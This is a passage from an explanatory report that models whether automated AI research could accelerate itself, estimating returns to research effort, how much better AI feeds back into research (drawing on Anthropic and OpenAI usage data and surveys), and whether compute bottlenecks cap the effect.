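This is a large reduction in uncertainty, but the Bayesian method adds little to the simple ratio of growth rates. For computer vision, the ratio is 1.45 and the Bayesian median is 1.44. For reinforcement learning, they are 1.66 and 1.58. In chess, where the data were good enough to check, the ratio was far too high. If the same correction applied to computer vision, r would be about 0.5. No one knows whether it does, because computer vision has no detailed record of progress to test it on.

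The separate estimates of λ and β are even less certain. In their 2026 paper, Chan and 21 co-authors, including Eth and Davidson, use λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01. These values are averages of Ho and Whitfill's central estimates for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models, not new measurements. Dividing λ by β gives r = 1.386.

A λ above 1 is unusual because duplicated work normally keeps it below 1. With λ at 1.40, doubling the number of researchers would make discovery 2.6 times as fast, as though each new researcher made the others more productive. Ho and Whitfill themselves call such values unrealistic.

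The high λ probably comes from the method, since a single growth rate can't separate λ from β. In Erdil and colleagues' calculations, both start with a median of 1. The computer vision data implied a ratio of λ to β of about 1.4, which raised λ to 1.41 and left β at 0.99. The 90 per cent interval for λ still runs from 0.29 to 6.02. For Stockfish, where the data can separate the two parameters, λ is far below 1.

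The value of λ strongly affects how much a sudden expansion of the research workforce would speed up discovery. Chan and colleagues estimate that one leading developer has enough chips to run the equivalent of 2 million to 200 million top researchers, assuming that expert-level AI costs as much to run as today's systems. Leading companies now employ thousands. A thousandfold increase in research labour would make discovery about 16,000 times as fast if λ were 1.40, but only about 15 times if λ were 0.39.

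Neither figure is a safe prediction. Ho and Whitfill point out that the idea production function was designed for economies in which research effort grows by a few per cent a year. It sets no limit on how much research can happen in parallel, so it implies that enough researchers could make any amount of progress in five minutes.

### What an r of 1.39 would imply

Suppose, despite these doubts, that Chan and colleagues' values are right and AI does all the research on fixed hardware. The exponent m is then 1 + 1.40 − 1.01, or 1.39. They also assume that software improvements double the efficiency of AI training every 4.5 months. Treated as a growth rate, this is the natural logarithm of 2 divided by 4.5, or 0.154 per month. The formula for the singularity gives

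t* = 1/(0.39 × 0.154) ≈ 16.7 months

This calculation, which Li and colleagues also make, illustrates the formula and is not a forecast. It assumes that AI does all the research from the start, that r never changes, and that neither chips nor training time slows progress.

Chan and colleagues calculate that if the first doubling of efficiency takes 4.5 months, progress would be ten times as fast as it is today after about 17 months. Each doubling multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.39, or 1.31, so a tenfold increase takes about 8.5 doublings, and each doubling takes 76 per cent as long as the one before.

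The similarity between 16.7 and 17 months is a coincidence. Chan and colleagues treat 4.5 months as the actual length of the first doubling, so in their calculation progress becomes ten times as fast at about 17 months and the singularity comes at 19 months.

By that point, AI software would have to be about 370 times as efficient on the same chips. No one knows whether a gain that large is possible. Forethought expects r to fall as software approaches its physical limits, and to reach zero at those limits. If r fell to 1 after a 30-fold gain, progress would settle at a little under four times its starting pace.

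The date of the singularity is also very sensitive to r. For language models, Ho and Whitfill's interval for r runs from 1.07 to 3.21. With β held at 1.01 and the same starting growth rate, the singularity is almost eight years away at the lower end and less than three months away at the upper end. With r fixed at 1.386, halving both λ and β doubles the wait from 16.7 to 33 months.

### How fast are algorithms improving?

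Every estimate of r depends on the measured rate of progress in algorithms, which is uncertain. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* notes that many of the fiercest debates about AI depend on this rate, including whether automated research would accelerate.

Published estimates of efficiency gains in language models range from about 3-fold to 10-fold a year. Epoch AI estimated that training efficiency doubled about every 8 months between 2012 and 2023 (95 per cent interval: 5 to 14 months), or 2.8-fold a year. Chan and colleagues use a more recent estimate of 4.5 months, or 6.3-fold a year. An informal analysis found that the cost of running a language model of fixed ability had halved every 3.6 months since November 2021, a fall of about 10-fold a year.

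The 10-fold annual fall in the cost of running a model overstates software progress, because that cost also falls when chips get cheaper or companies accept lower profits. The 8-month figure probably understates total software progress, because it leaves out improvements made after the main training run, such as fine-tuning and better tools. Forethought settles on a doubling time of 6 months, or 4-fold a year, for both training and running models.

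The rate also depends on the task. OpenAI found that the efficiency of training image recognition systems doubled every 16 months between 2012 and 2019, while the efficiency of training systems to play the video game Dota doubled every 25 days over a much shorter period. The price of reaching a given score with a language model has fallen 9-fold to 900-fold a year, depending on the score and the task.

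If research effort grows at the same rate, faster progress implies a higher r. For example, 10-fold progress gives an r about twice as high as 3-fold progress, because r compares rates of exponential growth and the logarithm of 10 is about twice the logarithm of 3. However, a recent burst of fast progress could be temporary, as one apparently was in chess.

### Does computing power count as research effort?

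Estimates based on publications leave out the computing power that researchers use for experiments. Ho and Whitfill therefore made a second calculation with data on OpenAI from 2022 to 2025. The company's spending on computing power grew about 3.7-fold a year and its staff about 2.3-fold. In 2024, it spent about $1 billion on computing power for research and $700 million on salaries, so computing power was 59 per cent of the total. A calculation that leaves out staff who don't do research and includes pay in shares gives about 75 per cent. Ho and Whitfill use two thirds as a central value.

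With these weights, research effort grew about 3.2-fold a year. If algorithmic efficiency grew 3-fold a year, r was about 0.96, just below the threshold. If effort were measured by staff alone, r would be about 1.3.

With the same weights and a fixed supply of chips, the pass-through s is one third, so acceleration would require r to be above 3.

The table applies these figures to different rates of algorithmic progress.

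| Gain in efficiency per year | r, effort as staff only | r, effort as staff and chips | r·s, chips fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 1.3 | 0.96 | 0.32 |
| 4-fold | 1.6 | 1.2 | 0.40 |
| 6.3-fold | 2.2 | 1.6 | 0.54 |
| 10-fold | 2.7 | 2.0 | 0.67 |

If only staff are counted as research effort, every rate in the table gives an r above 1. If chips count as effort and their supply is fixed, none of the rates is high enough for growth to accelerate. Algorithmic efficiency would have to grow more than 30-fold a year for that to happen.

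Ho and Whitfill apply the same factor of one third to their estimates from publications, which puts all the central values below 1. The highest, for language models, falls from 1.9 to about 0.6, and the top of its 90 per cent interval falls to 1.07.

This is the most important correction to the published estimates, but it depends on a simple formula for how researchers and chips combine. It also assumes that better software doesn't reduce the compute that experiments need. The correction should be smaller if better software does reduce that compute, and larger if research requires experiments at the largest scale.

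### Adding gains in capability

The estimates in the table of domains measure only gains in efficiency, but AI systems also learn to do things that earlier systems couldn't. Forethought argues that these gains in capability have mattered more, since most of AI's recent economic value comes from new abilities rather than cheaper versions of old ones.

Forethought starts from an r of about 1.4 for image recognition. It first raises r by up to a factor of two because improvements in training combine with others, such as fine-tuning and running models faster. It cites an analysis in which single techniques applied after training often improved efficiency more than 5-fold in particular domains, and occasionally about 100-fold. Next, it adds up to another factor of two for new capabilities, which brings its estimate to between 1 and 4. Finally, it lowers the range to between 0.5 and 2 because the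 supply of chips would be fixed.

All three adjustments are judgements, not measurements. r would be 0.7 if neither upward adjustment were justified and the reduction for chips were a factor of two, and 2.8 if both upward adjustments applied in full. Forethought's conclusion that acceleration is "at least decently likely" therefore depends heavily on its judgement about unmeasured gains.

Estimates of r can also double-count progress. Developers can use a more efficient training method to build the same system for less money or a better system for the same money. If an estimate already includes the gain in training efficiency, adding the better system as a separate gain in capability counts the same improvement twice. If an estimate includes progress from fine-tuning and tools, it should also include the people who work on them as part of research effort.

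The feedback loop depends on how much research a better system can do. Chan and colleagues consider the case where all software progress comes as greater training efficiency. They assume that doubling this efficiency produces a system that does the work of twice as many researchers, which they call "potentially questionable". With r at 1.386, the break-even point (r·s = 1) is a system that does the work of 1.65 times as many. At 1.5 times as many, r·s is about 0.8 and progress slows, while at three times as many, r·s is about 2.2.

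Either result is possible. Chan and colleagues suggest that even a huge number of mediocre researchers might not replace one genius, in which case making researchers more capable would be worth more than adding more of them. Ho and Whitfill agree that the returns to intelligence could be very high. But they add that intelligence has probably grown much more slowly than efficiency, so using it to measure progress would lower r.

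### How sceptics read the same data

Even if every number in the table of domains is correct, software progress might not accelerate by itself. Epoch AI gives the most weight to chess, which has the best data, and treats the chess result as weak evidence against acceleration. It finds an r above 1 "very plausible" for software but concludes that the data are not strong evidence for a singularity driven by software alone.

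The main reason given for caution is that hardware and software have improved at similarly rapid rates. More computing power lets researchers try more complex ideas, some of which then make software more efficient. An estimate that attributes all software progress to researchers would therefore be too high if the supply of chips stopped growing. Chan and colleagues accept this point and give the example of the transformer, the design behind modern language models, which brings large gains in big training runs but relatively small gains in small ones.

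Forethought raises the related concern that if the supply of chips were fixed, diminishing returns could be much steeper than they have been so far. Each time companies built larger computers, researchers could look for methods that worked at that new scale, where no one had yet found the easy improvements. Without larger computers, they would have no new scales to explore.

In *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (2025), Josephson reported his University of Chicago team's finding that the algorithmic improvements that raised capabilities most at large scale also took the most computing power to find and test. If this pattern continues, a fixed supply of chips would make the most valuable improvements the hardest for automated researchers to find.

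The estimates are also only partly independent. Forethought's starting point of 1.4 is Epoch AI's result for computer vision. Ho worked on both the 2024 survey and the 2025 re-examination, which use the same statistical method. Chan and colleagues average the results of the re-examination. Agreement among these sources is weak confirmation because an error in the original data or method would affect them all.

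But an r below 1 wouldn't necessarily mean slow progress. Forethought considers a case in which r is 0.7 and software efficiency doubles in the first month after full automation. The next four doublings take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, so software becomes about 30 times as efficient in less than a year, even though progress is slowing.

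## How strongly does present AI assistance feed back into AI research?

AI research can accelerate by itself only if r·s is above 1, where r is the returns ratio and s is the pass-through from better AI to research effort. In September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues published a rough estimate of 0.6, which is below that threshold. The estimate relies heavily on one survey of one company's staff, and they think the feedback is getting stronger.

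AI companies have also begun to publish figures on how much of their own research AI does. Some are dramatic, such as a 45-fold rise in the code each engineer contributes. But AI can speed up research a great deal without s being large.

### Speed-ups and feedback

Suppose a laboratory gives its researchers an AI assistant that makes each of them twice as productive, and later assistants are no better. The idea production function becomes

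dA/dt = k·(2R)^λ·A^(1−β) = (2^λ·k)·R^λ·A^(1−β)

The assistant has multiplied k by 2^λ. The power of A is still 1 − β, so m has not changed.

With λ = 0.8 and β = 0.5, the growth rate rises by 74 per cent, but a team of fixed size returns to its old rate once A has roughly tripled. The laboratory stays ahead of where it would have been, but its progress does not keep accelerating. A larger k can't produce a singularity if m is below 1, but if m were already above 1, it would bring the singularity closer, since doubling the growth rate halves the time left.

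If the assistants improve along with the technology, so that each doubling of A raises research effort by half, then R is proportional to A^s, where s is log 1.5/log 2, or about 0.585. With the same λ and β, m rises from 0.5 to 0.97, and slightly stronger feedback would take it past 1.

A researcher who is twice as productive with AI could be in either situation. Telling the two apart requires measuring the gain at two or more levels of AI capability while holding the number of people and chips constant. If the gain stays the same as AI improves, it belongs in k, and if it grows, it contributes to s.

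### From research effort to capability and back

Cunningham and colleagues calculate r·s by multiplying r by the effect of algorithmic efficiency on AI capabilities and by the effect of capabilities on research effort. They measure capabilities with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single score that Epoch AI computes from many benchmarks.

They start with r, the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by that of research effort. They assume that efficiency triples every year, and that the number of staff and the computing power for experiments triple too. This gives

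r = ln 3/ln 3 = 1

Staff and experimental computing power grow equally fast, so how a laboratory divides its budget between them does not affect the calculation. The calculation leaves out growth in the computing power used to run AI researchers because laboratories have not published how much they spend on it.

Across models trained with different amounts of computing power, the ECI rises by about 6.5 points each time that amount increases by a factor of e (about 2.72), or about 4.5 points per doubling. Cunningham and colleagues assume that doubling algorithmic efficiency has the same effect as doubling computing power.

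Defining capability as the exponential of the ECI converts the 6.5 figure into an elasticity. Each additional ECI point then raises the logarithm of capability by 1, which is counted as a 100 per cent rise. The choice of scale does not affect the result, because a different scale would change the second and third numbers in opposite directions and the changes would cancel out.

The remaining number is the percentage by which one more ECI point raises research effort. For r·s to exceed 1, it has to be above

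1/(1 × 6.5) ≈ 0.15

Gaining one ECI point through better algorithms takes about 15 per cent more algorithmic efficiency, which eventually takes 15 per cent more research effort if r is 1. The loop can therefore sustain itself only if a model that is one point better adds at least that much effort. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so by this calculation Anthropic would be at the threshold if switching to Opus 4.8 made its research 15 per cent more productive.

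To estimate the actual gain, Cunningham and colleagues begin with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025 alongside its coding agent, Claude Code. Studies from that time did not clearly show that AI made engineers more productive, and one found that it slowed them down. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher, and Anthropic staff have since reported that AI makes them about four times as productive. If productivity rose fourfold over 16 points, each point added about 9 per cent, because 1.09 multiplied by itself 16 times is about 4. The strength of the loop is then

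r·s = 1 × 0.09 × 6.5 ≈ 0.59

So each doubling of algorithmic efficiency raises research effort by about half, whereas self-sustaining acceleration would require it to double.

With Chan and colleagues' r of 1.386 instead of 1, r·s is about 0.81 and the threshold falls to about 11 per cent per point. An even higher r could reverse the conclusion. If algorithmic efficiency grew tenfold a year, the fastest of the common estimates, while inputs still tripled, r would be 2.1 and r·s about 1.2. With the same growth in inputs, r·s would reach 1 if efficiency grew about sevenfold a year.

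Feedback can matter a great deal even below the threshold. Suppose outside inputs, such as people and chips, make research effort grow at the rate g_X, and the feedback adds s·g_A to that. In the long run,

g_A = r·(g_X + s·g_A), so g_A = r·g_X/(1 − r·s)

Technology eventually grows about 2.4 times as fast as it would without feedback if r·s is 0.59, and about 5 times as fast if r·s is 0.81. In both cases growth settles at a steady rate, and it would fade if companies stopped adding people and chips.

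Two staff members at METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, co-wrote the paper. In a note on the paper, METR researchers describe the model's calibration as "very loose" and a first draft. They consider the effect of AI capabilities on algorithmic progress the most uncertain part of the model, and they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

### What the 9 per cent rests on

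Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a March 2026 poll of 130 employees from its research teams. The median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview, then Anthropic's most capable model, as they would have without any AI. The question covered only the kinds of projects they would have worked on anyway.

Anthropic expects the true gain was somewhat lower, because many respondents may not have thought carefully about the question. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which assesses an earlier Anthropic risk report, also cites METR research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys. In METR's own survey in early 2026, technical workers reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times.

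Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* disputes the poll's result. Its low-confidence best guess is that AI speeds up the work of Anthropic's staff by a factor of about 1.55, or 1.75 for research engineering alone. The author thinks well-informed employees who have considered the question in detail would give a figure closer to 1.5 than to 4.

The table shows how r·s depends on the total gain in productivity over the 16 ECI points. It uses unrounded growth rates, so a fourfold gain gives 0.56 and 0.78 instead of 0.59 and 0.81.

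| Gain in research productivity | Gain per ECI point | r·s if r = 1 | r·s if r = 1.386 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.55-fold | 2.8 per cent | 0.18 | 0.25 |
| 2-fold | 4.4 per cent | 0.28 | 0.39 |
| 4-fold | 9.1 per cent | 0.56 | 0.78 |
| 6-fold | 11.8 per cent | 0.73 | 1.01 |
| 12-fold | 16.8 per cent | 1.01 | 1.40 |

Even if the staff were right about the fourfold gain, there are reasons to think 9 per cent is too high. If people's work accounts for a third of research effort and computing power for the rest, making people four times as productive raises total effort only about 1.6-fold, and r·s is 0.19. Anthropic's staff also compared working with Claude to having no AI, so their answers include the benefit of the extra chips the company set aside to run Claude. The pass-through should include only the gain from better AI on the same chips.

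However, the 9 per cent is an average over more than a year, and it could hide a sharp rise. If AI made researchers 1.5 times as productive after the first 8 points and 4 times as productive after all 16, then with r at 1, r·s would have been 0.33 over the first half and 0.80 over the second. Cunningham and colleagues think the gain per point has been increasing. They note that the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 raised research productivity far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2, because the earliest models were almost useless to researchers.

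Cunningham and colleagues' formula also omits the gain from software improvements that let the same chips run more copies of an AI researcher. It counts only the gain from making each copy more capable. Including the additional copies would raise s.

Another problem with the comparison is that staff estimated their gain from Mythos Preview, but the 16-point difference is between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Opus 4.8. The same estimates would imply a gain of about 12 per cent per point if Mythos Preview was only 12 points ahead of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and about 7 per cent if it was 20 points ahead.

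The ECI may not be the best measure of the abilities that matter for research, either. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd compares it with Anthropic's own index. His best guess is that Anthropic's index includes more coding and other long tasks that AI does on its own, while gains at the top end of the ECI depend more on progress in mathematics. He would give Anthropic's index more weight because he thinks such coding skills matter more for starting a feedback loop.

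### A check that doesn't use surveys

Cunningham and colleagues describe another way to estimate the gain per point, based on how laboratories spend their money. They write the effective AI workforce as

N = K·C^γ

Here K is the computing power that runs AI researchers, C is capability and γ is the value of more capability compared with more copies. If a laboratory divides its budget efficiently, the elasticity of research effort with respect to the AI workforce equals S_K, the share of research spending used to run AI. Each ECI point then raises research effort by γ·S_K.

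Older data on the trade-off between training a better model and running one for longer imply a γ of 0.15 to 0.3. With γ at 0.3 and r at 1, the loop reaches the threshold when running AI takes about 51 per cent of research spending. With γ at 0.15, it can't reach the threshold, because the share would have to exceed 100 per cent. If the share is 10 per cent, r·s is only 0.1 to 0.2.

These figures are well below 0.59, but they are no more reliable. The estimate of γ combines separate studies that used different tasks and different generations of models. Cunningham and colleagues also had almost no data on S_K.

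A filing by Anthropic has since given some indication of S_K. Business Standard's *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs* reports that the company valued its internal use of Claude at customer prices, and that this value first exceeded monthly staff costs, excluding pay in shares, in April 2026. The value grew more than 250-fold between January and September. If it grew at an even pace, it doubled every month and was about 30 times staff costs by September.

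The true share of research spending can't be worked out from this figure, because customer prices are usually higher than the cost of running a model, and the figure includes sales and operations but leaves out the cost of experiments. Still, if running AI now takes half of Anthropic's research budget, this method gives an r·s of 0.5 to 1.0, several times the value for a one-tenth share. The growth in internal use is therefore some evidence that s has risen.

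This evidence is weaker than it looks because the method assumes the company has already found the most productive way to divide its budget. A company that doubles its use of AI every month may still be learning how much is worthwhile.

The 250-fold growth mostly reflects a larger input. When a company moves chips from other uses to running AI researchers, research effort rises even if the technology hasn't improved. This speeds up progress as a larger k would, but it doesn't change m.

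### OpenAI's spending on research agents

OpenAI reported similar growth in July 2026, saying that the share of its research computing power used to run AI for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months. Cunningham and colleagues take this as a sign that AI has become much more valuable in research. But this growth also means that research effort is rising faster than their calculation assumes, which lowers the estimate of r unless algorithmic progress has sped up too.

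For example, suppose running AI makes up a tenth of research spending and grows 100-fold in a year, while other inputs triple. Research effort then grows by a factor of about 4.3. If algorithmic efficiency still triples, r falls from 1 to 0.76. Part of this decline would be temporary, because new effort takes time to produce its full gain.

According to the programmer Simon Willison (2026), who reproduces a chart from a September OpenAI report, the median researcher at OpenAI spent close to zero on coding agents in February, about $150 a day in June and roughly $600 a day by late August. Over a year of 250 working days, $600 a day comes to $150,000, which is comparable to a salary.

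The increase was steepest from late July, and Willison guesses that staff gained access then to the model later released as GPT-6 Astra. If he is right, researchers use more AI when it becomes more capable, which is a necessary part of the feedback. But the chart doesn't show how much additional research the spending produced, so it doesn't provide a value for s.

### Counting code

The figures on code attract the most attention. Claude wrote a low single-digit percentage of the code merged into Anthropic's codebase before Claude Code's release in February 2025, and more than 80 per cent by May 2026. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which the company filed in October to sell shares to the public, puts Claude's share of code contributions in September at more than 90 per cent, according to Infobae's *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* (2026).

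The rise from 80 to 90 per cent may partly reflect a change in what Anthropic counted. The 80 per cent figure covers lines of code merged for production use. By May, the company's leaders had estimated that the share was 90 per cent or more with scripts and experimental code included. Infobae points out that the prospectus does not define "contribution", and that no outside party has verified several of the company's operating figures.

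The share of code that AI writes doesn't directly affect k or s. If a task that took programmers a day to code now takes them a day of instructing and correcting Claude, the share rises from 0 to 100 per cent but research is no faster. The share also can't exceed 100 per cent, while the gain from better AI could keep growing after the share reached that limit.

Code per engineer is closer to a measure of productivity. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer merged 8 times as much code per day as in 2024. In the third quarter, the average engineer contributed more than 45 times as much. If code were a good measure of research effort, effort per person would have risen 5.6-fold in about three months. With r at 1, this would put the loop above the threshold unless Claude gained more than 11 ECI points in that time. Claude had taken more than a year to gain 16.

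This is better read as a reason to distrust code as a measure of research. Anthropic says the 8-fold figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures the quantity of code rather than its quality. Some of the additional code does useful work that nobody would otherwise have done. In April, for instance, Claude made more than 800 fixes that reduced one type of error by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that this would have taken a person four years. Such work may improve the company's products without making its algorithms more efficient.

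In the filing, Anthropic says that using Claude to build the next Claude is "continuously accelerating our pace of development". Hiring could also accelerate its progress. Its staff grew from 940 at the end of 2024 to 5,300 in September 2026, or about 2.7-fold a year, close to the tripling that Cunningham and colleagues assume. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the claim. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI, as the company's core business plan.

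### How much research does Claude lead?

In September 2026, Anthropic introduced an index of how much of its AI research and development Claude does. The index uses Epoch AI's scale, which runs from AL0, with no AI involvement, to AL5, where AI works without any human involvement. At AL3, AI does large parts of a task under close direction. At AL4, which Anthropic describes as Claude leading the work, AI completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises.

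According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Claude led 26 per cent of the work in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February. More than 90 per cent was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5. Reuters' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* gives a starting figure of 1 per cent in March. Anthropic based the ratings on internal records, including messages between staff.

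To illustrate how far this is from a measurement of s, suppose Claude had taken 26 per cent of the work off people's hands entirely and left the rest unchanged. The staff could then do 1/0.74 times as much, a gain of 35 per cent. Claude models have improved by roughly one ECI point a month since February 2025, so the increase in output would have come over about 6 points. If r were 1, r·s would be about 0.33.

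The true value could be higher or lower. People still spend time supervising the work Claude leads, which reduces the gain. But Claude also speeds up much of the work it doesn't lead, and when a model does a task better than a person would, the gain could exceed the time saved. A single reading of the index describes how much Claude helps at one moment, so at most it can help estimate k. Repeated readings could help estimate s if Anthropic also published the effect on research output and how much computing power Claude used.

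### Tests of research ability

Anthropic also tests each new model on the same research tasks, which comes closer to measuring how the benefit of AI changes with capability. In one test, Claude speeds up the code that trains a small AI model as much as possible. Claude Opus 4 averaged about a threefold speed-up in May 2025, and Mythos Preview reached about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours for a fourfold speed-up.

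The test is relevant to s because the task stays the same while the model improves. But it covers only one well-defined type of work, and the size of the speed-up depends on how inefficient the original code was. Anthropic warns against treating the measured speed-up as a speed-up in real training. The result shows that better models contribute more to this kind of work, but it doesn't measure how much they raise total research effort.

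In another test, Anthropic assessed models' judgement using 129 moments in real research sessions where a researcher had taken an unhelpful detour. It asked the models what they would do next. A separate Claude model, which could see how the session ended, rated Claude Opus 4.5's suggestion better than the researcher's choice 51 per cent of the time, and that of Mythos Preview, about five months later, 64 per cent of the time.

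This result doesn't mean that Claude has better judgement than Anthropic's researchers, because Anthropic deliberately chose moments when people had gone wrong. In another 127 cases where the researcher had made a strong choice, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20 per cent of the time. The improvement between models is still relevant to s, because people have mostly kept the choice of the next experiment for themselves.

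Anthropic has also given Claude a whole research project, which was to investigate whether a weaker AI model could reliably supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers spent about a week on the problem and closed 23 per cent of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the best the strong model could achieve. Claude agents closed 97 per cent, using 800 combined hours of work and about $18,000 of computing power. However, people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, and the method did not transfer cleanly to full-scale models. The project also tested AI at only one level of capability, so it can't be used to estimate s.

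### Measuring the pass-through directly

The most direct evidence would come from comparing two models within a laboratory. Cunningham and colleagues suggest a randomised trial to measure how much additional AI capability raises productivity. A company could, for instance, give half of its research teams its newest model and the other half the previous one, with equal computing budgets. If the new model was one ECI point better and its teams made 5 per cent more progress, r·s would be about 0.33, assuming r is 1. Repeating the trial with each new model would show whether s was rising.

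Such trials are expensive and would slow down some of the company's teams. A cheaper option is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice as many researchers, twice the computing power, or both. Their answers would be guesses, but would help show how much of a gain in researchers' productivity becomes a gain in total research effort.

Cunningham and colleagues also ask for data that companies already have. These include the computing power used to train models since 2024, which would improve estimates of algorithmic progress, and separate counts of researchers and engineers. They also want to know how well AI performs on real problems in training language models, and how the results compare when a laboratory spends the same amount on people, on AI or on both.

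In its prospectus, Anthropic credits Claude's work on its successors with improving the company's "compute multipliers", advances that let it train and run models with fewer resources. A yearly series of these multipliers would measure algorithmic efficiency almost directly. Combined with data on staff and chips, it would show whether efficiency was growing faster than the added inputs could explain.

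## Could scarce computing power or unautomated tasks keep the exponent below one?

Either constraint could. Progress accelerates by itself only while r·s is above 1, and the pass-through s may fall as AI improves. Research needs chips for experiments and, for now, people for some tasks. If better software multiplies AI labour without adding chips or people, each addition to that labour raises research effort by less than the last. No one knows how quickly s would fall, and the first attempt to estimate this from AI companies' data produced two opposite results.

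### When more labour stops helping

Under the formula R = L^(1−a)·C^a, 1 per cent more research labour L always adds the same percentage to research effort, even if a million researchers share one chip. Economists have a more general formula that drops this assumption:

R = [a·C^ρ + (1−a)·L^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ−1)/σ

Here a is the weight on computing power C, and σ is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace the other. If chips become 1 per cent cheaper relative to researchers, a company that minimises its costs raises its ratio of chips to researchers by σ per cent. When σ is above 1, the inputs are substitutes, so enough labour can make up for a shortage of chips. When σ is below 1, they are complements, so a shortage of either one limits the total. At σ = 1, the formula reduces to the simpler one.

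With equal weights and σ = 0.5, it reduces to

R = 2·C·L/(C + L)

Suppose C and L both start at 1, so R is also 1. Ten times as much labour raises R to 1.82, and unlimited labour raises it only to 2. The elasticity of R to labour is C/(C + L), which starts at one half and falls towards zero as labour grows. Under full automation on fixed hardware, this elasticity is the pass-through s.

| AI labour | R if σ = 0.5 | s | R if σ = 1 | s | R if σ = 2 | s |
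|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 1 | 0.50 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 1.33 | 0.33 | 1.41 | 0.50 | 1.46 | 0.59 |
| 10 | 1.82 | 0.09 | 3.16 | 0.50 | 4.33 | 0.76 |
| 100 | 1.98 | 0.01 | 10 | 0.50 | 30 | 0.91 |
| unlimited | 2 | 0 | unlimited | 0.50 | unlimited | 1 |

With λ = 0.8 and β = 0.5, m starts at 0.9 in all three cases. If σ is 0.5, m falls towards 0.5, its value with no AI help. If σ is 1, m stays at 0.9. If σ is 2, m passes 1 once AI labour has grown about 2.8-fold, and then rises towards 1.3.

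Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, derive general conditions for explosive growth when research is fully automated and hardware is fixed. If σ is above 1, r must be above 1. If σ is exactly 1, r·(1−a) must be above 1. If σ is below 1, β must be negative, which would mean that even a fixed team of people would produce accelerating progress. They consider this fairly implausible.

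However, this rule describes the long run. Even if chips and labour are complements, the ceiling on research effort could be high enough for research to speed up a great deal before the shortage of chips stopped it from accelerating further. If computing power and labour have equal weights, unlimited labour raises effort 2-fold when σ is 0.5, 16-fold when σ is 0.8 and 512-fold when σ is 0.9. The ceiling also depends on how scarce chips are at the start. With σ at 0.5, it is only 1.5-fold if computing power has a weight of two thirds, but 10-fold if its weight is one tenth.

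### What AI companies' choices reveal

Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from the behaviour of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They had 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. If companies minimise their costs, then

log(C/L) = constant + σ·log(wage/price of computing power)

The slope of this line is σ. Computing power became much cheaper relative to researchers over the decade, and the companies used far more of it per employee. The estimated σ is 2.58, which implies that computing power and researchers are strong substitutes.

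Whitfill and Wu's other version of the model assumes that researchers need experiments close in size to the leading models. The input is therefore the number of such experiments a company can run, which is its research computing power divided by the computing power it uses for training. Training runs grew so quickly that the price of one such experiment rose faster than wages. Companies nevertheless spent a growing share of their money on computing power, as they would if experiments and researchers were complements. The resulting estimate of σ is −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ were zero, additional labour would achieve nothing without additional experiments.

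The data can't show which version is right. Whitfill and Wu had no data series for research computing power, so they assumed it was always one third of training computing power, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption makes the number of near-frontier experiments the same for every company in every year, and they warn that the estimate near zero could therefore be badly wrong. Cunningham and colleagues cite another estimate for OpenAI in 2024, in which experiments took about 90 per cent of research and development computing power and final training runs took 10 per cent. The two sources may define research differently, but the gap shows how poorly outsiders know this ratio. The estimates of σ would be the same under any other constant ratio, but they could change substantially if the ratio varied over time.

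The estimate of 2.58 is also uncertain. It falls to 1.49, with a standard error of about 0.7, when Whitfill and Wu use only data from 2020 onwards, and to 0.89 when they calculate the price of computing power differently. They describe these results as qualitatively similar, but 0.89 is below the threshold of one and, with equal weights, would cap research effort at roughly 300 times its starting level.

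Even if better accounts gave a precise estimate of σ for the past decade, it might not apply to automated research on fixed hardware. Over that decade, computing power grew much faster than the number of researchers. Automation on fixed hardware would instead add researchers without adding chips, resulting in far more researchers per chip than any company has ever had.

### Do experiments have to grow with the models?

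Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) describes the need for large experiments as one of the strongest objections to acceleration through software alone. The objection is most convincing if researchers can't tell from small models what will work in large ones.

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, provide the most detailed evidence on this. They tried to explain an earlier estimate that the efficiency of training language models rose 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023. They removed modern improvements from a small transformer, measured how much more computing power it then needed, and compared transformers with LSTMs, an older type of neural network. At small scale, all the improvements they tested, plus generous allowances for those they couldn't test, accounted for less than a 100-fold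 gain in efficiency.

Most of the missing gain seems to appear only in large training runs. In their experiments, the transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew from about 8-fold to 29-fold as they trained to a higher standard. By extrapolation, the advantage was about 77-fold at 2017 computing budgets, and switching to an early form of transformer gave a 352-fold gain at 2023 budgets. A better balance between model size and training data added another 3.7-fold at 2023 budgets. These two changes account for 88 per cent of the gain they could reconstruct, on a logarithmic scale.

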